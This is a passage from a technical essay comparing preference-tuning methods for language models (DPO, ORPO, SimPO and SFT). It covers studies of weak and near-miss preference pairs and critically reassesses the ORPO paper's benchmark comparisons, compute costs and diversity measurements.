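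On real preference data, DPO also produced larger gains than SFT, both for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. A reward model scored the responses, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

One of Tajwar and colleagues' simulations comes closer to ORPO because its loss has the same general form. The responses were strings of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the baseline was trained to imitate the best of several sampled responses. Tajwar and colleagues then added a term that lowered the probability of the dispreferred responses, much like unlikelihood training. The combined loss clearly beat imitation alone and closed the gap to a purely contrastive method, though these short strings are very different from ordinary text.

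### Pairs of weak answers

A harder test is whether a model can learn from chosen responses that are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that it can, provided that the rejected responses are worse still. They first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. The best remaining source was Vicuna-33B, an older open model. They then trained two Llama models on what was left and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks:

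| Model | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO improved the larger model by only 0.6 points, but SFT on the same chosen responses made it 7.8 points worse. SFT lowered its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9. Geng and colleagues tried several learning rates and either one or two epochs, so a single bad setting probably doesn't explain the drop.

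In a second test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the chosen responses itself, so they could not be better than what it already wrote. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied the rejected ones. DPO on 50,000 such pairs raised the larger model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the chosen and rejected responses swapped lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but all are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

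The largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model that had finished the SFT stage of the Tülu 3 recipe. The recipe's original preference data contain responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o judge them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these pairs with responses from two small models of the same family and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. The averages cover 11 benchmarks:

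| Preference pairs used for DPO | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

One pair from the best small-model dataset is about a girl who brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide on a day when three students are absent. The 3B model subtracts 26 cupcakes and answers 4. The 1.5B model follows almost the same steps but leaves out the two adults and answers 6.

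The label "weak" needs qualification, because Qwen 2.5 3B has nearly the same average as Tülu-3-8B-SFT (57.5 against 57.2) and scores much higher on the MATH benchmark (63.1 against 31.2). Tülu's rise to 42.6 on MATH may therefore come partly from moving closer to a model that is better at math. IFEval is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because training on Qwen's pairs raised Tülu's score from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen itself scores 64.0. More than a third of the total gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where Tülu's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1.

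The model also became easier to jailbreak. Its average score on three tests of resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7, compared with 79.1 after training on the original pairs. Geng and colleagues note that Qwen 3B is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the model may have learned this weakness from the pairs along with the strengths. That cannot be the whole explanation, because resistance also fell (to 82.0) with the Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama model is the more resistant one. Still, a contrast between two models includes every consistent difference between them, even those the developer never meant to teach.

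### Three headings over two

The clearest demonstration uses a trait that a program can count. Geng and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for responses with exact numbers of bold headings, then trained the same model on them. Before training, it wrote 5.9 headings on average when a prompt asked for some:

| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
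| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings the model wrote towards three, while DPO with the same chosen responses increased it. The results from the reversed and equal pairs rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings regardless of the data.

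After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, the model reached 81 headings and put almost every word in bold, which no user would want. The pairs did not indicate where to stop, and DPO's reference model did not prevent the overshoot. SFT can overshoot too, since training on nine headings produced almost 25. A term that kept three-heading responses likely, as ORPO's SFT loss does, would probably have prevented the jump to 81, but it would also have worked against any improvement beyond three.

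### How large the gap has to be

To study the quality gap, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible combinations. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu-3-8B-SFT improved more as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, but wider gaps brought no further benefit. The original Tülu 3 pairs fit the same curve, which may explain why much weaker pairs could match them.

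Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. They paired the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or the 14B model. In these runs, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, as they do in other cases of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are far better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. They did not test that explanation separately.

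The quality of the chosen responses mattered less under DPO than under SFT. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and stronger models gave larger gains. DPO helped even with chosen responses from the 1.5B model, and its gains levelled off once the chosen responses were about as good as Tülu's own. DPO with 3B chosen responses beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. That comparison somewhat favors DPO, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already imitated responses from strong sources and had less to gain from further imitation.

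Training can succeed even if about a fifth of the pairs have the worse response labelled as better. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs comparing the 3B and 1.5B models. Relabelling the pairs according to GPT-4o's preferences gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for always preferring the larger model's response.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that this can work in logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. The correct label is 1 if the inner product of $x$ with a fixed vector $\theta^*$ is positive, and 0 otherwise. The student is another vector, $\theta$. Its error rate is its angle to $\theta^*$ divided by 180 degrees, so a student at 36 degrees is right 80% of the time.

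Two teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label, $y_c$, to the worse one's, $y_r$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\bigl[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\bigr]$$

One gradient step adds $\eta \, (y_c - y_r) \, x$ to the student's vector. If the teachers agree, the labels cancel and the vector doesn't change. If they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's label, even when that label is wrong. Averaged over all inputs, the step is proportional to $u_c - u_r$, where $u_c$ and $u_r$ are the teachers' vectors scaled to length 1.

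The useful part of $u_c - u_r$ is its component along $\theta^*$, which is always positive because the better teacher is closer to $\theta^*$, however bad both teachers are. The remaining components are noise from the teachers' errors. They do the most harm when they line up with the student's errors, but randomly chosen errors are almost perpendicular to each other in a space with many dimensions. For an 80% accurate student and teachers at 70% and 60%, the proof shows that at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student when the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

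The improvement can be very small and easy to lose. If all the errors are exactly perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2%, up from 80%. Training for slightly more than twice as long brings it back to 80%, and training forever leaves it at 57%, below both teachers. Imitating the better teacher would take it to 70%. Real preference losses are less prone to this decline, since the sigmoid in DPO shrinks the update on pairs that the model already separates well. Even so, the example shows how the same signal can first improve a model and then ruin it, as with the headings.

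The theorem also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models trained on similar text probably share many mistakes, so a contrast between two of them could reinforce a mistake the student already makes.

### The same idea in a full training pipeline

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, applies the idea to long reasoning. The developers had Qwen3-32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, for 200,000 prompts in all. They also ran SFT on the chosen responses alone, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

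| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO produced large gains in mathematics and code, but its IFEval score was slightly below that of SFT.

Unlike the models that wrote the weak pairs in the earlier experiments, Qwen3-32B scores far above the model in training, averaging 83.2 on these benchmarks, yet imitating it still did harm. The developers conjecture that its responses were weaker than the data their model had already seen in SFT. If so, the strength of the model that wrote the chosen responses is a poor guide to whether imitation will help, and what the student has already imitated may matter more.

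The benefit lasted through the next training stage. In a single run of each recipe, the average score was 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT and 74.1 when DPO came in between. The developers also found that stopping early was important for preference tuning, which fits the logistic-regression example.

Preference training can fail because of the training setup, even when the pairs of chosen and rejected responses are good. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the same Olmo 3 pairs with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The first attempt left the model less accurate than it was after SFT. Two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the subnetworks were still running with settings meant for earlier stages, and they changed the top subnetwork for 54% of tokens. Switching them off cut this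 to 5%, and DPO then improved helpfulness and preserved the model's reasoning.

### Near-misses

The rejected responses in Olmo 3 came from a model about one-fiftieth the size of the one that wrote the chosen responses, so the responses in each pair probably differ in many ways. A nearly correct rejected response isolates the mistake better, as the goldfish poem did.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied the effect of incorrect answers in training using multiple-choice questions. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on correct answers and another on incorrect answers, both with ordinary SFT. To answer a question, they subtracted the second model's log-likelihood for each option from the first model's and picked the option with the largest difference. This design let them vary the number of correct and incorrect examples separately, which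 DPO does not allow.

One of their questions is which substance is a compound. The answer is table salt, and salt water is a tempting wrong answer. Suppose the first model gives table salt a log-likelihood of −0.9 per character and salt water −0.8, so it would choose salt water on its own. If the second model gives them −1.1 and −0.6, subtracting its scores from the first model's leaves 0.2 for table salt and −0.2 for salt water, so table salt is chosen.

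On ARC-Challenge, SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, and adding the second model raised it to 81%. Most of the second gain came suddenly, between 64 and 256 incorrect answers. Going from 64 to 128 incorrect answers added almost 15 points with only eight more updates, whereas doubling the number of correct answers usually added less than one point. Hamdan and Yuret also combined the second model with the untrained Mistral-7B in place of the first model. This worked nearly as well, so the correct answers contributed little.

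Wrong options from the same question worked best as negative examples, followed by wrong answers to other science questions. Even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, which suggests part of the gain has little to do with learning about mistakes. Subtracting a second model's score also reduces the advantage of options that are common phrases. The second model could also have learned what test writers' wrong options tend to look like, which would help on a test where most options are wrong.

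Hamdan and Yuret also tracked likelihoods on test questions. SFT on correct answers barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones, while the model trained on wrong answers sharply distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. This supports the concern behind ORPO. However, their method answers a question by comparing two models and cannot easily generate text, while ORPO has to build the contrast into a single model that generates text.

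Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, studied near-misses in written solutions to mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to be convincingly wrong. It earned the highest reward for a well-formatted solution with sound-looking reasoning and an incorrect final answer. They then took three models that had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning and trained them with DPO to prefer their own correct solutions to these plausible wrong ones. In a comparison run, the rejected responses were ordinary wrong answers from rejection sampling. The table gives the mean over seven benchmarks:

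| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary wrong answers | Plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

These means differ from the published averages, which divide the sum of the seven scores by eight. By either calculation, plausible wrong answers raise the averages by well under one point, although the paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%. The largest gain on a competition test, from 11.0 to 14.7 on AIME 2024, is about one more problem out of 30. The more convincing result is that ordinary wrong answers lowered all three models' averages, in one case by more than four points.

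DPO can lower a model's scores when good answers end up on the rejected side. In an ablation, Di and colleagues stopped requiring the generator's answers to be wrong, and DPO on the resulting pairs lowered a Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 27.0. With the requirement in place, DPO raised the average from 33.3 to 34.5.

The success of near-misses is compatible with the finding that wider quality gaps are better, as long as what matters is a clear difference on the trait the developer cares about. The cupcake solutions have nearly the same wording and layout, but one is right and the other is wrong. By contrast, two good essays from a 72B and a 32B model may differ only slightly on every trait.

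### The case for better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the chosen responses matter most and that the rejected ones have a fairly limited effect. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so a different starting model can't explain the disagreement with the main weak-pair test. For each prompt, they used a reward model to sort five responses into quality tiers, then ran DPO on different combinations. These are the results for UltraFeedback prompts on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7:

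| Chosen | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen one moved it by 10.7. But a better chosen response also widens the gap between the two if the rejected one stays the same, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

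They also ran SFT on the best responses alone. Setting that run beside the best-over-worst DPO run gives a direct measure of what the rejected responses added. Each score is the mean of three runs:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU (knowledge) | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
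| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SFT achieved 97% of DPO's gain. On MMLU and IFEval, SFT brought no improvement, and DPO scored more than three points higher. The rejected responses therefore seem to add almost nothing on the test that Pan and colleagues emphasise, but they matter on others. On their second set of prompts, from Open Assistant 2, DPO led SFT by about two points on both AlpacaEval 2 and MMLU, and the two were almost equal on GSM8K.

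Pan and colleagues themselves compare SFT with a different version of DPO, in which the model in training writes the rejected responses. The two scored within two points of each other on every test, and there is a mathematical reason for this. When $\beta$ is small, the sigmoid is nearly linear, and the DPO update is roughly proportional to the chosen response's gradient minus the rejected response's gradient. If the rejected responses are samples from the model itself, their average gradient is zero:

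$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

Because the probabilities always sum to 1, the rejected gradient cancels out, leaving only the chosen gradient and a weak pull towards the reference model. This cancellation does not occur with ORPO's usual data, where other models wrote the rejected responses before training began.

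Another of their results suggests that DPO can go beyond its chosen responses. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions that the chosen and rejected responses come from, and the two responses in a pair are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Pan and colleagues take this to mean that chosen quality limits what DPO can achieve, and call it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones. But the formula allows such responses. Suppose the number of headings in a response follows a bell curve, centred on 3 for chosen responses, 2 for rejected responses and 5.9 for the reference model, with the same width for all three. The ratio grows exponentially with the number of headings, and the optimum is a bell curve centred on $5.9 + 1/\beta$.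 With $\beta = 0.1$, the centre is 15.9 headings, far more than in any chosen response. Equal pairs leave the centre at 5.9, and reversed pairs move it down, as in the actual experiment.

The different ranges of responses in the two studies can largely explain why their findings differ. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses helps until they are as good as the model's own, and some of the lower tiers in UltraFeedback come from old models whose responses are probably worse than that. They also found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stops mattering beyond a certain size, and even the smaller gaps in the other study may exceed that size. This is hard to confirm because one study measured quality with GPT-4o's five-point ratings and the other with a reward model's scores.

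The chosen responses also came from different sources. Pan and colleagues selected the best of several responses with a reward model, which probably favours traits that the GPT-4 judge in AlpacaEval also rates highly. SFT can train a model to reproduce those traits directly. In each of Geng and colleagues' Tülu datasets, a single small model generated all the chosen responses, so there was less to gain from imitating them.

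### What weak chosen responses would do to ORPO

ORPO's SFT loss should pull a strong model towards weak chosen responses. Geng and colleagues tested only DPO and SimPO, neither of which has an SFT loss. Training on the best weak pairs with SimPO raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score from 57.2 to 62.4, one point less than DPO. Because SimPO and ORPO score responses in similar ways, the contrastive part of ORPO could probably learn from such pairs by itself.

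DPO gives the chosen and rejected gradients equal weight, so any harm common to both kinds of response can cancel. ORPO at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives the rejected gradient only a small fraction of the chosen gradient's weight, so less of that harm can cancel.

A rough calculation, using ORPO's weights for the example pair from the derivation of its loss, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that imitating the chosen responses would cost a model 8 benchmark points, that imitating the rejected ones would cost it 12, and that the effects add up in proportion to the weights:

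| Method | Weights (chosen, rejected) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1, 0 | −8.0 |
| Equal-weight contrast | 1, 1 | +4.0 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.048, 0.038 | −7.9 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 1.48, 0.38 | −7.3 |

On these assumptions, ORPO would improve the model only if $\lambda$ were above about 11, many times the values Hong and colleagues used. The effects won't add up this simply over a whole training run, but the calculation suggests that on weak pairs, ORPO at its usual settings would behave much more like SFT than like DPO.

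This matters less in the setting ORPO was designed for. Hong and colleagues applied it to pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and almost any reasonable chosen response is better than what such a model writes. The risk is greater when ORPO is applied to a model that has already had good post-training. A direct test would be to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with ORPO on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs at several values of $\lambda$, with a comparison run that uses SFT on the same chosen responses.

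## The ORPO authors' benchmark comparisons

ORPO beat SFT wherever Hong and colleagues obtained scores for both. It did slightly worse than DPO on the smallest models and clearly better on the larger ones. These results don't show how much the odds-ratio penalty contributed, because most of the ORPO models could train for up to ten epochs, while the SFT baselines trained for only one.

### Small models with a reward model as judge

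The most controlled comparison used OPT models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues trained each model on HH-RLHF and, separately, on UltraFeedback. They used four methods: SFT on the chosen responses, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by PPO, and ORPO. They then trained another OPT-1.3B as a reward model on the same preference data and had it compare the models' answers to test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that ORPO won:

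| Dataset | Model | Against SFT | Against SFT, then DPO | Against SFT, then PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 125M | 84.0 | 41.7 | 66.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 350M | 82.7 | 49.4 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 1.3B | 78.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 125M | 73.2 | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 350M | 80.5 | 50.5 | 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.3B | 69.4 | 57.8 | 65.7 |

Each figure is an average over three rounds, with a standard deviation of about one point or less. That variation probably reflects only the randomness of sampling answers, so results from a second training run with a different random seed could differ by more.

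Hong and colleagues emphasise that ORPO's win rate over DPO rises with model size on both datasets. But its win rate over SFT is lowest at the largest size on both datasets, which suggests that DPO got worse rather than that ORPO got better. A rough calculation supports this. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate $w$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(w/(1-w))$. For the 125M model on HH-RLHF, ORPO leads SFT by 1.66 and trails DPO by 0.34, so DPO should lead SFT by about 2.0, a win rate of 88%. The same steps for the other models give:

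| Model | Implied DPO win rate over SFT, HH-RLHF | Implied DPO win rate over SFT, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 88% | 74% |
| 350M | 83% | 80% |
| 1.3B | 59% | 62% |

Win rates need not combine this neatly, but the drop at 1.3B is large on both datasets. Hong and colleagues used the same learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1 for every DPO run, and the drop may have occurred because those settings suited the larger model less well.

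Using a reward model as the judge also affects the comparison with SFT. A reward model trained on preference pairs learns whatever separates chosen from rejected responses in that dataset, including superficial traits such as length. ORPO and DPO train on the same contrast, while SFT never uses the rejected responses. The win rates over SFT are therefore good evidence that ORPO learned the preferences in the data, but weaker evidence that people would prefer its answers. PPO trained against a 350M reward model but was scored by the 1.3B one, and Hong and colleagues partly attribute its low scores to this mismatch.

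They sampled the answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. At this setting, a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes produce a poor token. Their diversity results suggest that ORPO concentrates its probability more than DPO does, so a lower temperature might have narrowed ORPO's lead.

### Larger models on AlpacaEval

For the larger models, Hong and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 and its older version, which counts wins over text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. All the ORPO models in this table trained on UltraFeedback:

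| Model | AlpacaEval 1 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.63 | 0.78 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.80 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 Chat (7B) | 71.34 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 Chat (13B) | 81.09 | 7.70 |
| Llama-2 (7B), ORPO | 81.26 | 9.44 |
| Zephyr-α (7B) | 85.76 | 8.35 |
| Zephyr-β (7B) | 90.60 | 10.99 |
| Mistral-ORPO-α (7B) | 87.92 | 11.33 |
| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | 91.41 | 12.20 |

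The scores date from early 2024 and are low by later standards, as the results of Pan and colleagues showed.

Phi-2 is the only larger model for which the paper reports SFT, DPO and ORPO scores. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT, DPO and ORPO won the equivalent of about 1, 6 and 51 of 805 comparisons. The first two results are so close to zero that the test can hardly distinguish them, so the older version of AlpacaEval is more informative. There, ORPO leads DPO by 21 points, far more than chance would explain. DPO leads SFT by only 2.3 points, and each score has a standard error of about 1.8. DPO usually adds much more than that, so the DPO baseline was probably weak.

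Hong and colleagues had no usable Llama-2 baseline of their own. They trained one model with SFT and another with SFT followed by DPO, but report that neither model's outputs could be evaluated. They take this as support for ORPO, which learned both the domain and the preferences from the same limited data. The baselines could equally have failed because of a problem with the training setup. SFT generally works on Llama-2, since Meta used it as the first step in making the Llama-2 Chat models.

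The ORPO model also beat even the 13B version of Llama-2 Chat on AlpacaEval 2. However, Meta trained the Llama-2 Chat models on different data, with human preferences, whereas the ORPO model was trained on GPT-4's ratings and then judged by GPT-4.

### Mistral-ORPO and Zephyr

The Mistral-ORPO models have a stronger competitor in Zephyr-β, which also started from Mistral-7B and trained on UltraFeedback pairs. Zephyr-β also went through SFT on 200,000 conversations from another dataset. Mistral-ORPO-α is the fairer comparison because it used the ordinary version of UltraFeedback, whereas Mistral-ORPO-β used a version cleaned by Argilla, a data-labelling company. The α model leads Zephyr-β by only 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 1 point, and trails it by 2.7 points on the older AlpacaEval.

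The source of the scores also matters when the gaps are this small. Hong and colleagues took Zephyr's scores from the official leaderboard but list 12.20% for Mistral-ORPO-β. Its leaderboard score is 12.57%, according to the model-card data on bartowski's Hugging Face page, *Llamacpp Quantizations of mistral-orpo-beta*. This 0.37-point difference is slightly larger than the α model's lead over Zephyr-β.

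Long answers don't seem to explain the β model's score. Its length-controlled win rate on the leaderboard is 14.7%, higher than its uncontrolled rate, according to the ORPO code repository of KAIST AI, the Korean graduate school where the authors worked.

Other tests give a mixed picture:

| Test | Zephyr-β | Mistral-ORPO-α | Mistral-ORPO-β |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.23 | 7.32 |
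| IFEval (%) | 42.3 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| ARC (%) | 62.0 | – | 60.7 |
| MMLU (%) | 61.1 | – | 59.5 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 84.4 | – | 85.0 |
| Winogrande (%) | 77.7 | – | 79.6 |

ORPO's clearest win is on IFEval. The standard error of each score is about two points, so leads of 8 and 11 points are unlikely to be due to chance. But Hong and colleagues took Zephyr's score from a post on Twitter, and a different evaluation setup could account for part of the gap. The MT-Bench scores are practically equal. Hong and colleagues point out that their models never trained on multi-turn conversations, while Zephyr's SFT data contained many. They also found that Mistral-ORPO-β was weak at coding and mathematics, and they suspect that 61,000 training examples were too few.

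Data cleaning had about as much effect as the choice of method. The β model, trained on the cleaned data, scored 3.5 points higher than the α model on the older AlpacaEval, 0.9 higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.8 higher on IFEval.

Hong and colleagues conclude that ORPO uses data efficiently, and the comparison supports that, since ORPO on UltraFeedback alone roughly matched a pipeline with more than four times as many examples. The comparison does not establish that the penalty was responsible, because SFT on the chosen responses from UltraFeedback, without the 200,000 conversations, might also have come close to Zephyr.

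### Unequal training and a missing control

The baselines and the ORPO models differed in learning rate and number of epochs as well as in loss. SFT ran for one epoch with a maximum learning rate of $10^{-5}$. DPO started from the SFT model and ran for three epochs at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Hong and colleagues kept the DPO checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, which was usually the first or second. ORPO ran for ten epochs at $8 \times 10^{-6}$, and for the OPT models, Phi-2 and Llama-2 they again kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. The Mistral models trained for one epoch, according to the caption of the ORPO paper's first-page chart.

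An ORPO model could therefore be trained to imitate each chosen response up to ten times, compared with once for the SFT baseline. The extra training could matter a great deal for a pretrained model that has not yet learned to answer as an assistant. Hong and colleagues do not report which ORPO checkpoints they kept. If these came from the first or second epoch, the difference in training length was small.

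Phi-2 is an example of why this matters. At its $\lambda$ of 0.25, ORPO weights the chosen gradient by 1.12 and the rejected one by 0.095 for the example pair from the derivation of the loss. Most of each update was therefore imitation, as in the SFT baseline, but ORPO may have trained for several more epochs. The score rose from 0.11% to 6.35%. A small penalty could produce such a gain if its effects accumulate over many steps, but longer imitation could also produce it. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, SFT on good responses alone achieved nearly all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2.

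The ORPO paper does not include a control that would separate these explanations: an ORPO run with $\lambda = 0$ and everything else unchanged, including the learning rate, the number of epochs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Such a run is just longer SFT. If Phi-2 then scored about 6%, the penalty would have contributed little, and if it stayed below 1%, the penalty would account for most of the improvement.

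A fair test against DPO would need two further changes. First, the SFT stage before DPO should run until the model stops improving, since a weak starting point also gives DPO a weak reference model. Second, both methods should get the same amount of tuning. Hong and colleagues used a different $\lambda$ for Mistral, Llama-2 and Phi-2, which suggests they adjusted it for each model, but they kept DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout.

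The OPT comparison has the same problem with epochs, and Hong and colleagues do not say which value of $\lambda$ they used for its win rates. They used $\lambda = 1.0$ when they recorded the probabilities of OPT-350M. If they used the same value for the win rates, the penalty had a much larger weight in training the OPT models than in training Phi-2, Llama-2 and Mistral.

### Training time and memory

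The case for ORPO's lower cost is stronger than the case for its higher scores. Hong and colleagues timed one epoch of UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B on two A100 GPUs:

| | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per epoch | 12.6 | 5.5 |
| Largest batch per GPU | 1 | 4 |

ORPO took 56% less time than DPO, not counting the SFT stage that precedes DPO. Hong and colleagues attribute the saving to ORPO's not using a reference model, which halves the number of forward passes.

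Halving the forward passes accounts for less than half of the time saved. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, and both methods need one backward pass per response. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, DPO needs 4 units for a pair's forward passes and 4 for its backward passes, or 8 in total. ORPO needs 2 and 4, or 6 in total. This 25% reduction would bring 12.6 hours down to about 9.5.

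Most of the remaining four hours probably came from the larger batch, since GPUs work more efficiently when they process several examples at once. DPO's frozen reference model takes up memory that ORPO can use for more examples. The frozen model needs only about 2 bytes per parameter, while the model in training typically needs about 16 for its weights, gradients and optimiser state. But when the GPUs are almost full, even a small saving can make room for several more examples. Computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance would free the same memory for DPO, so the measured gap partly reflects how Hong and colleagues ran DPO.

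The saving is also per epoch and may not hold for a whole training run. At the measured speeds, ten epochs of ORPO on a model of this size would take 55 hours. Three epochs of DPO would take about 38 hours, plus perhaps three hours for an epoch of SFT. The recipe for Phi-2 and Llama-2 may therefore have taken longer with ORPO than with DPO, because choosing the best of ten checkpoints requires training all ten. ORPO is clearly faster when one epoch is enough, as it was for the Mistral models.

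### How varied the answers are

Hong and colleagues also measured the variety of the answers. They took 160 AlpacaEval prompts and sampled several answers to each at a temperature of 1.0 (the paper gives both five and eight as the number). Google's Gemini-Pro converted each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents the text. They then computed the average cosine similarity between answers, first for different answers to the same prompt and then for answers to different prompts. A higher number means less variety:

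| Model | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 0.801 | 0.602 |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| Llama-2, SFT then DPO | 0.889 | 0.566 |
| Llama-2, ORPO | 0.901 | 0.509 |

The ORPO models gave more similar answers when they answered the same prompt repeatedly, but more distinct answers to different prompts. Hong and colleagues infer that ORPO concentrates probability on the desired tokens and makes answers more specific to the instruction. They call their embedding-based measure lexical diversity, although embeddings capture meaning and style as well as word choice. The printed formula mistakenly divides by two instead of multiplying by two, so it could never give a value above 0.25.

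For answers to the same prompt, the Llama-2 difference is only 0.012, and the baseline is the DPO model whose outputs Hong and colleagues could not evaluate on AlpacaEval. Both DPO baselines seem to have been poor at answering questions, which could by itself explain much of this pattern. A model that often goes off topic gives less consistent answers to one prompt, and its answers to different prompts depend less on the prompts. More epochs of training could also make ORPO's answers more alike. The table has no row for SFT alone, so readers cannot tell from it whether the penalty affected variety at all.

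Low variety doesn't matter to someone who asks a factual question once, but someone who wants ten ideas for a story would notice it. Low variety could also hamper later reinforcement learning, which samples several answers to a prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards.

### ORPO outside the original paper

Hong and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7B and left larger models to future work. Within weeks of the preprint, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, worked with Argilla and KAIST to train a much larger model with ORPO, Zephyr 141B, starting from the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x22B. OpenRouter's *Zephyr 141B-A35B* (2024) lists the release date as 12 April 2024. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *zephyr orpo 141b A35b v0.1*, the model has 141 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for any one token. The "35b" in the name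 comes from a miscalculation.

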